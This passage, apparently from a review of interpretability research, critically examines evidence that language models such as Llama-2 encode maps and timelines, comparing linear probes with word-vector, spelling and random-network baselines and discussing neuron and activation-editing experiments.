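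The comparison favors the article vectors, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Llama-2 has to work out which place "Georgia" refers to, whereas each article vector already belongs to one place. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, and Gurnee and Tegmark chose their places from Wikipedia by page views. An article on a town is likely to link to its region and country, so the vectors are trained on something close to a list of neighbours, which is more than word co-occurrence. The places with article vectors are also the easier ones, since Llama-2's R² drops to 0.70 for latitude and 0.71 for longitude on places without them.

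Barenholtz tested no language model larger than Llama-2-7B, so the results don't show whether the advantage of the 70-billion-parameter version also comes mostly from sorting places into countries.

### A predictor that knows only the country

The country-mean oracle, which is given only each place's true country, reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, the share of the variance that lies between countries. Llama-2-7B's total score is 0.88, so knowledge of countries would be enough to reach it.

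Within a continent, the oracle orders latitudes with a correlation of 0.92, and Llama-2 does so with 0.80. Barenholtz then replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average of its predictions for that place's country. Although this removes all detail within countries, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The probe therefore places the centres of countries nearly correctly, and most of its error is scatter around them.

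To test for knowledge of location within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and true positions, then correlated what remained. The oracle scores zero on this test by construction. Llama-2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. In the same test on historical figures within centuries, nothing scored above 0.12. He takes both results as signs that the transformers' advantage lies mostly in sorting items into coarse categories.

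For dates, that reading is hard to defend. Within a single century the true years hardly vary compared with the probe's errors, so even a good timeline would order people poorly. If predictions and true values follow a joint bell curve, and a share *s* of the variance lies within groups, then a predictor with no special knowledge of the groups has an expected within-group correlation of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 s}{1 - R^2 + R^2 s}}$$

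Centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in year of death, so *s* is 0.004. For countries and latitude, *s* is 0.04. The table compares this calculation with Barenholtz's measurements.

| Input | Year of death, expected | Year of death, measured | Latitude, expected | Latitude, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

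The correlations measured within centuries are almost exactly what a smooth, blurry timeline would give, so they are no evidence that the probe sorts people into centuries first. The correlations within countries are all lower than a smooth, blurry map would give, and sorting by country would also lower them. These expected figures are rough, because real coordinates don't follow a bell curve.

### Why a probe gets better at local order after losing the countries

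Barenholtz subtracted country information from the activations and refitted the probe. The refitted probe had an R² of 0.01 or less, but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe had. For Llama-2, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. For Pythia, it rose from 0.20 to 0.47 for latitude and from 0.12 to 0.49 for longitude.

Subtracting the same vector from every place in a country shifts all their predictions by the same amount, so the subtraction itself can't have improved their order. The improvement comes entirely from the new weights, and a small calculation shows why the old weights ordered the places so poorly.

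Suppose latitudes have a variance of 100, with 96 between countries and 4 within them. Each activation has two entries. The first is the average latitude of the place's country plus an error with variance 10. The second is the place's offset from that average plus an error with variance 12. If the country averages, offsets and errors are all independent, least squares weights the first entry by 96/106, or 0.91, and the second by 4/16, or 0.25.

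| | Weight on country entry | Weight on local entry | R² | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| Country removed, probe refitted | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The full probe gives the first entry a large weight because 96 of the 100 units of variance depend on it. But the error in that entry differs from town to town, and that weight carries the error into the predictions. Within a country, these errors have a variance of 8.2, while the useful local entry contributes only 1.0. Once the differences between countries are removed, the first entry contains only error, and the refitted probe gives it no weight.

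So minimising squared error over the whole world favours a probe that places countries well, even if it leaves a lot of disorder within them. The probe's weak local ordering is partly a result of this training objective, and it understates the local information in the activations. Conversely, the 0.55 comes from a probe that could not place anything on a world map.

Word associations account for some of that local information too. After removing country information, Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors could still predict. Llama-2's correlations fell from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude. Removing a random part of the activations with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. In terms of squared correlation, the static vectors explain about a third of Llama-2's local ordering for latitude and nearly half for longitude. Historical figures lost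 almost all of their ordering within centuries, with the correlation falling from 0.13 to 0.03.

### Leaving out continents and periods

Barenholtz also held out each of five continents in turn, and did the same with five blocks of death years containing equal numbers of people. He pooled the predictions for all the held-out groups before calculating R². For the transformers, he fixed the layer in advance so the held-out group could not influence the choice.

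| Input | R², latitude | R², longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

These scores look much worse than the proximity error of 0.164 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for held-out countries, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. One reason is that leaving a whole continent out of the training data also removes the neighbours that help a probe place a missing country.

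Proximity error barely penalises a probe for putting a country in the right direction but too near the middle of the map. R² penalises this more because it sums squared errors in degrees. R² also ignores the fact that longitude wraps around, which matters for Oceania, where the median longitude errors ranged from 148 to 181 degrees.

An R² of zero is a misleading reference point here as well, because it is the score for guessing the average of all the places, including those on the left-out continent. A probe trained without that continent can't learn that average, and the average of its training data lies further from the missing places. With Barenholtz's counts of places and rough midpoints for each continent, always guessing the training average would give a pooled R² of about −0.35 for latitude and −0.65 for longitude. Llama-2 is therefore somewhat better than that guess on latitude and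 level with it on longitude. Both sets of averaged word vectors are worse than that guess on both coordinates.

For the five equal blocks of years, the same guess would score −0.56 times the share of the variance that lies between blocks. If that share is four-fifths, the result is −0.45, and every input in the table beats it, Llama-2 by a wide margin. A probe must extrapolate beyond its training data for the earliest and latest blocks, where Llama-2's median errors were 509 and 337 years. For the middle blocks, it only has to interpolate. Llama-2's median error for people who died between 1600 and 1814 was 97 years, about the same as its 101 years with a random split. A probe with separate features for each century would place these people near the average of the other periods and miss by roughly 300 years or more.

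This agrees with the small loss in accuracy from leaving out a century in the original study. Llama-2's activations seem to hold something like a continuous timeline, but GloVe also reached an error of 183 years on that block, so part of the continuity can be recovered from the vocabulary writers use for each era.

### Counting letters

Garg's baseline uses even less. It consists of counts of every run of two, three or four characters in a name. "Osaka" contains "Os", "sa", "ak" and "ka", then "Osa", "sak" and "aka", then "Osak" and "saka". Garg trained a ridge regression, an MLP and two models built from decision trees on these counts, picked the best on a validation set, and scored it on the test items. He calls the result a floor, meaning the predictability that is available before anyone looks at the language model. The gap between the floor and the best achievable score is the headroom,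 and he reports how much of it a probe recovers:

$$\text{share of headroom} = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

The 1 in the denominator is a perfect score. Nobody can estimate the true ceiling, because the location of an unfamiliar town doesn't follow from a list of other towns. The ceiling must be below 1 for ambiguous names, which makes the reported shares too low, but a stronger spelling-based predictor would raise the floor, which makes them too high. Garg therefore treats the shares as approximate. He used exactly the input strings that Llama-2 had received and took the probe scores from the published results for linear probes.

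| Dataset | Spelling floor | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
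| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

On world places, the letter counts score slightly higher than the averaged word vectors, even though they use nothing learned from text outside the list of names. The two studies score somewhat different items, and Garg's nonlinear predictors may have helped. Still, the result suggests that averaged word vectors, like spelling, get much of their score by showing which language a name comes from. On historical figures, the letter counts also score slightly higher, at 0.60 against at most 0.57 for the word vectors.

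The floor for art and entertainment is low, possibly because the split keeps each creator's works together, so a predictor can't learn a band's name from one song and use it to date another. The probes look best in this category. On headlines, the 7B model recovers only a fifth of the headroom above the floor.

The probes clearly fail to beat the floor on New York City. The floor's 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, and the 7B probe scores below it while the 70B probe falls inside it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, and a predictor based on the names does as well as the 70B probe. Gurnee and Tegmark had pointed out that the largest model does best on New York and suggested that larger models may form spatial models of cities. Garg answers that larger models could equally be better at using cues in the names. The probes' barely better than chance performance on held-out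 boroughs is consistent with Garg's explanation.

A linear probe on Llama-2 can score below a predictor that uses only the letters of a name, even though the model receives the name as input. A single activation doesn't have to keep every letter in a form that a weighted sum can read, and the probe, with its 4,096 weights, is compared here with the best of four predictors. The 0.22 shows only that the published probe recovered no more than the names alone can predict, not that Llama-2-7B lacks knowledge of New York.

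Garg ran the same check on a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. His floor, which records who placed each disc but never flips any, gets 80% of the squares right. A linear probe that classifies squares as black, white or empty gets 74%, which is below the floor. A linear probe that classifies squares by whether they belong to the player to move or the opponent gets 99% and recovers 92% of the headroom. The ceiling is known to be exactly 100% because the moves determine the board, so the conclusion is firmer than any for places.

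### Floors and selectivity

For New York City, the smallest model's probe does no better than the spelling floor, although its selectivity of 0.22 looks like modest success. Selectivity is that high because a probe trained on fully shuffled coordinates scores about zero on new places. The spelling floor is more demanding because it keeps the true labels, and with them every regularity that links names to places.

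A spelling floor doesn't measure the probe, as selectivity does. A control task run on recurring words can show that a probe is large enough to memorise them. If an MLP probe computed coordinates from distances to landmarks, the spelling floor would stay the same, and the probe would get credit for the whole gain over that floor.

Neither measure detects a map imposed by the probe. The country-mean oracle would recover about 90% of the headroom above the spelling floor on world places, because spelling is a poor guide to a name's country. Llama-2-7B's share of 0.70 therefore shows that the model encodes a good deal about where names belong, but not whether it encodes how the countries are arranged.

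The share of headroom recovered also depends heavily on the baseline. When the baseline is Wikipedia2Vec's article vectors, on the items they cover, Llama-2-7B recovers about half of the headroom for places and a tenth or less for year of death. With the spelling baseline, it recovered 46% for year of death. A predictor given letter counts can learn only from the names and the training labels, while static vectors also supply fixed associations from a large body of text. Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines so that readers can see how the conclusion changes.

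Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can also understate what the activations add. A probe and a spelling count might both score 0.3 for different reasons, and together they might score 0.5. Conditional probing, which Garg discusses, fits one predictor to the baseline and the activations together and measures how much the activations add. In theory, the share of the headroom it gives is at least as large as the share from subtraction. For New York City, such a test might reveal information in the activations that comparing two separate scores hides. Barenholtz ran the reverse test on his two datasets and found that adding static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia already contained nearly all the useful information in the static vectors.

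### Networks with random weights

Another baseline uses the language model's architecture without its training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely run this comparison. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions using a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests.

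The paper's example applies a simple probe to the activations of a BERT model with fully random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. The probe still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive or negative. The paper reports that testing probes against randomised networks eliminates some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller. Random copies of a network may differ very little from one another, so a pretrained model can score only slightly higher than they do and still be many standard deviations above them. The random copies' score is therefore worth reporting too.

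For place names, that score would depend on which weights are random. If only the layers above the trained input vectors are randomised, as Hewitt and Liang did with ELMo, the network has learned nothing about combining words. A probe on it should still score well above zero, because the input vectors already hold word associations, which alone gave an R² of about 0.5 in Barenholtz's experiments. If the input vectors were random too, each token would have an arbitrary vector, and a probe could only learn where names containing that token tend to be, much like a probe on Garg's letter counts.

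In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe recovered a point's position almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 features. But that network's input was a smooth function of the position, and the network that Altmeyer and colleagues probed received noisy coordinates. A place name provides neither, so a high score from an untrained network on names would have to come from the tokens.

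## Relying less on the fitted probe: seed axes, single neurons and interventions

Every baseline so far still uses a fitted probe. Some researchers instead limit how much the labels can supply. They define a direction from a handful of examples, look for one among the language model's individual neurons, or change the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

### An axis from four or six examples

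Feuerstein and colleagues fit no weights at all. They choose *K* pairs of seed texts, each with one late text *p* and one early text *q*, and add up the differences between their vectors. The score of any other text is the cosine similarity between its vector *c* and that sum:

$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - q_k), \qquad \text{score}(c) = \frac{c \cdot d}{\lVert c \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

For places, the seeds lie at opposite ends of the map. The vectors come from commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. These models include OpenAI's ada-002 (1,536 entries), Google's text-embedding-004 (768 entries) and several from Voyage AI. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, compares the ranking by score with the true order.

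The first test used roughly 32 State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, with the most widely separated ones as seeds. A single pair gave unstable scores, so Feuerstein and colleagues recommend at least three pairs. The table gives τ for three pairs.

| Speeches | voyage-lite-01 | ada-002 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Republican presidents | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Democratic presidents | 0.71 | 0.80 |

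These figures may be too high because the seeds may have been included in the scoring. Feuerstein and colleagues mention leaving them out only for a later test on news. Each seed is as similar as possible to itself, which pushes it towards its own end of the ranking. If all six seeds landed at the correct ends and the other 26 speeches were in random order, τ would average 0.33. For the 16 or so speeches from one party, it would average 0.58. More seeds would raise these levels, which may partly explain why τ rose with *K*. Most of the scores are still well above them, so the axis probably orders speeches that had no part in defining it. The two ends of the axis also differ in speaker, since the earliest speeches are by Reagan and the elder Bush and the latest by Trump.

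Two pairs of seeds were enough for places. Feuerstein and colleagues collected famous places and World Heritage sites and added a few extreme points, such as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault. With text-embedding-004, τ was 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude.

Four labels can't produce a map of 200 countries unless the vectors already contain a layout. Suppose each country had its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and the seeds for latitude were in Norway and Chile. The axis would be *u*_Norway − *u*_Chile, and every place outside those two countries would score exactly 0, so the axis couldn't rank them. A fitted probe could still produce an excellent map from the same vectors. So a τ of 0.795 from four seeds is better evidence of a layout in the vectors than a much higher R² from a fitted probe.

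The layout could still be coarse. If an axis sorted places into *m* equal groups in the right order, but ordered them randomly within each group, τ would be 1 − 1/*m*. That is 0.67 for three groups and 0.80 for five, so a few regions would account for both results.

The words in a name can distort the results too. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, and Feuerstein and colleagues suspect that its many replicas or the common words "statue" and "liberty" are the cause. In a second set of places, each name came with its country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the axis could have ordered the country names rather than the places. For this set, they split the globe into three arcs and found a τ of 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.85 from Tokyo across the date line to Manhattan. They take the last figure as a hint that the model represents longitude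 as a loop, but three arcs ordered separately need not join into one.

### Random seeds and the drift of the news

Only the news test had controls. Feuerstein and colleagues averaged the vectors of all articles that a newspaper's World section published on each day from May 2020 to October 2025, and chose the seed days in three ways:

- the first *K* and last *K* days;
- 2*K* random days, assigned to the early and late groups at random;
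- 2*K* random days sorted by date, with the first half as the early group.

The first method gave high correlations for every embedding model. The third gave even higher ones once *K* was large. They were also far higher than those from the second method, which should give a τ near zero. So the result doesn't depend on the first and last days being unusual.

A near-zero average for the random seeds is weaker evidence than it looks when *K* is small. Two random days still have different dates, so an axis between them may order the news well or backwards. Averaged over many draws, τ would be near zero even if every axis followed the calendar in one direction or the other. The average shows only that the labels determine which end is late. The spread of the individual results would show how strongly the vectors vary with time.

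The axis ordered days well between its seeds but failed on days before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that it follows the changing subject matter of the period and is not a universal axis of time. In preliminary runs they masked years, events and people's names, and the signal remained. With so few labels there is almost nothing to memorise, but word association could still fully explain the news results, and perhaps the speech results.

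### Neurons as ready-made probes

Each layer of Llama-2 contains thousands of neurons, which compute their own weighted sums of the activation and add multiples of fixed output vectors back into it. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probe. When they used those weights as a probe, the resulting sums followed the true coordinates or dates for every type of entity in the data. One such neuron, number 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

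Gurnee and Tegmark argue that a trained probe gives an approximate upper bound on how well the model represents space and time, and that a single neuron gives a lower bound, because no one trained the neuron on coordinates. But they picked the neuron using the probe, which was trained on coordinates.

Using the labels to choose a neuron can't have added much geographic information. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 352,256 in all, and identifying one takes about 18 bits. Storing one latitude per country takes about 1,500 bits by the rule used earlier for codelengths, so the choice could not have supplied a map.

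Searching so many candidates can still turn up a match by luck. Among 352,256 neurons unrelated to dates, the best correlation on 6,000 independent works would be about 0.06. If the works fell into only 20 clusters that each varied together, it would be about 0.8. The real case lies in between, and the fact that the neurons worked across entity types makes luck less likely. A fairer test, which Gurnee and Tegmark do not report, would repeat the search with a probe trained on a false map, with whole countries moved, and check whether it finds equally good neurons. If the real probe's neurons were clearly better, that would suggest the model uses something close to the true arrangement.

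So the lower bound holds for information that goes with position, but a neuron can correlate with latitude because it responds to something else. Gurnee and Tegmark set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten places in a set of Wikipedia articles where the model's next-word prediction suffered most:

| Neuron (layer, number) | Chosen as | Where predictions suffered most |
|---|---|---|
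| 20, 7573 | Space | All ten about climate, seven of them codes for tropical climate types |
| 20, 7423 | Space | Five where the next word is "Europe", others such as "Western" and "Southern" |
| 18, 9387 | Time | Names of songs, albums and people, mostly from the early 1990s |
| 19, 3610 | Time | Mostly titles, with two digits of years |

The first looks like a neuron for tropical climates and the second like one for Europe. Either would correlate with coordinates even in a model that had no coordinate system. The worst loss for the climate neuron, 2.1, corresponds to cutting the probability of the correct token to about an eighth. But the lists show only the ten worst cases for each neuron, without an average effect or a comparison with other neurons.

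Gurnee and Tegmark also held neuron 3610 at a fixed value at every token while the model completed prompts that gave a title and its creator and ended "was written in 19". Varying that value changed the predicted next digit, and so the decade, for a song, a film and a book. This is direct evidence that the neuron can influence a date. For comparison they did the same with nine "random" neurons, which are actually numbers 0 to 8 of the same layer. This matters little, because the numbering within a layer has no meaning. It is more serious that nine is a small sample and that the neurons weren't matched for the size of their output vectors or the range of values they normally take. Testing three famous works also provides little evidence about how often the effect would occur.

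### Pushing Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Some researchers no longer claim that a model uses a spatial representation just because a probe can decode one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) recovers the coordinates of Manhattan street intersections with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for the same network with random weights, but does not claim that the readout plays a causal role.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran an early intervention on coordinates in DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They first compared 100 countries without a probe. For each country, they ranked the others by distance between activations and by distance on the globe. The two rankings matched only weakly, with an average τ of 0.20 to 0.21, and the researchers did not consider this conclusive.

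They then trained probes to predict coordinates and used them to edit the activations. Each edit moves the activation *h* a small step in the direction that most reduces the probe's error *L* for a chosen position:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

A separate classifier, trained on the last layer, predicted the city's country. It became more accurate when the edits moved GPT-Neo's activations towards each city's true position and less accurate when they moved them in the opposite direction. Random noise had no effect. In one test, Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its prediction. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has learned an internal map.

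An imposed map predicts the same pattern. Give each country its own direction again, so that the probe's weight for a country is simply that country's latitude or longitude. The probe puts Tokyo at 36° north, 138° east. Buenos Aires is at 35° south, 58° west, so the errors are 71 and 196 degrees, and the first step changes the feature for country *c* in proportion to

$$-(71 \times \text{latitude}_c + 196 \times \text{longitude}_c)$$

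The table scales the changes so that Japan's is −100.

| Country | Rough midpoint | Change in its feature |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 36, 138 | −100 |
| South Korea | 36, 128 | −93 |
| China | 35, 105 | −78 |
| France | 46, 2 | −12 |
| Brazil | −10, −55 | +39 |
| Argentina | −34, −64 | +51 |
| United States | 38, −97 | +55 |

The scores of South American countries rise and those of East Asian countries fall, although the language model in this example has no arrangement of countries. The pattern comes from the coordinates stored in the probe's weights, which the edit writes into the activation. Training a probe on a false map would show whether such a pattern comes from the probe or from a map in the model. If an edit towards "Buenos Aires" on the false map raised the scores of whichever countries were near it on that map, the method would be moving country features around, and its results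 would not be evidence of a map in the model.

The gain in accuracy has a similar problem. The edit uses the city's true coordinates, which determine its country, so the experimenter is giving the classifier the answer.

The second experiment dropped the classifier and had GPT-Neo complete "… is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues edited the city's last token at layer 12 for 80 steps. Edits towards the true position raised accuracy by only 0.0018 and top-five accuracy by 0.0035. Edits away from it lowered them by about 0.50 and 0.70, to nearly zero, judging from a figure whose labels are partly mixed up. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its best, so extra spatial information couldn't help, while removing it sharply reduced accuracy.

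The asymmetry might also come from the procedure. With a linear probe and squared error, steps towards the true position shrink and stop once the prediction is right. Steps away from it multiply the error each time and have no stopping point, so after 80 of them the activation may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Those layers would then fail regardless of what the direction represented. Random edits of the same total size would have tested this, but Chen and colleagues describe a random comparison only for the classifier.

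### Editing dates and latitudes in larger models

Later studies edited larger models and had more success with dates than with places. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, shifted activations along directions that predicted the model's own answers to questions such as when the philosopher Karl Popper was born. As they increased the shift in Llama-2-13B, its answer moved from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and later years. They measured success by the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer, over 100 people or places not used to find the direction. The correlation was 0.84 for birth years and 0.55 for longitude.

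The same edits also changed answers to other questions. Shifting the birth-year direction moved the answer about the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68, which is reasonable because human lifespans are limited. But across all properties, the average correlation in Llama-2-7B was 0.65 for the property that the edit targeted and 0.53 for the others, so many directions may encode something as general as "a larger number". The gap was wider in the 13B model, at 0.85 against 0.58. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) provides similar evidence. Swapping the part of an activation that represents a year changes whether the model continues in the past or future tense, and the swap also works with four-digit numbers that aren't years.

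El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, edited the second name in questions such as whether one person was born before another. For birth and death years, these edits changed Llama-3-8B's answers far more often than random edits did. The difference was smaller for latitude, perhaps because the model answered only 56% of those yes-or-no questions correctly before any edit. Their measure counts every changed answer, including changes in the wrong direction.

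Modell tested whether edits could make Llama-2-7B give a chosen release year. He took the point for that year on the curve his method had found for release dates, and added a multiple of it to the activation at the last token of a work's title. He did this for 1,400 works, at each of 32 layers and for each of 70 target years, and recorded the probability that the model answered within two years of the target. The edits worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and had vanished by layer 20, even though a probe reads release dates from the later layers about as well as from the middle ones. By the later layers, the model has probably passed the date on to the tokens that produce the answer, so the copy left at the title no longer affects it. He did not test such edits on places.

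### Removing a direction does not remove the information

To show that a model needs a representation, researchers often delete the probe's direction and see whether the model gets worse. If *ŵ* is that direction with length 1, the edited activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Researchers take a large loss of accuracy after a deletion as evidence that the model relies on the information the probe decoded, and no loss as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* shows that neither conclusion follows unless the deletion removed that information, which researchers can check by fitting a new probe to *h'*.

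An activation with two entries shows how latitude information can survive the deletion of a probe's direction. Suppose latitudes have a variance of 100, and the entries are two noisy copies of a place's latitude, with independent errors of variance 10 and 40. The least-squares probe weights the first copy four times as heavily as the second and reaches an R² of 0.93. Deleting its direction leaves one combination, −1 times the first copy plus 4 times the second. The old probe now gives every place the same latitude, but the remaining combination still contains three times the latitude plus noise, and a refitted probe reaches an R² of 0.58. With thousands of entries and many partial copies, a refitted probe could lose almost no accuracy. The model's later layers may read either copy, so the deletion's effect on the model's accuracy depends on which copy the probe happened to weight more heavily.

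*Refit the Probe* tested networks on three tasks: tracking whether a running count is odd or even, composing permutations, and measuring how deeply brackets are nested. After one direction was deleted, a refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, a model could lose close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion even though the depth was still perfectly readable.

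The paper's remedy is to fit a probe, delete its direction, and refit until no linear probe beats chance, then remove all of those directions at once while the model runs. As a control, it removes an equal number of random directions. On the first two tasks, deleting one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the full set removed 78% to 98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while random sets removed at most 4%. So the models did rely on the information, although deleting one direction had suggested otherwise. In one run, however, no probe could read the answer at the probed layer after 23 deletions, and the model still solved the task.

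Complete removal was harder in larger models. In pretrained models with 768 entries per activation, deleting 256 directions brought the probe down to chance in only four of 16 cases. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. Successfully steering a model can also mislead. *Refit the Probe* cites a 2024 result by Makelov and others in which an edit changed the output as intended, but through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

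*Refit the Probe* did not test places or dates, but its objection applies to the zeroed neurons in Llama-2, since a model can work without one of several neurons that respond to Europe. Coordinates would add a difficulty that brackets don't have. A place's country nearly fixes its coordinates, so removing every direction that predicts latitude and longitude would also remove most of what identifies the country. If the model then failed to estimate the distance between two cities, we couldn't tell whether it had been using a map or recalling their countries.
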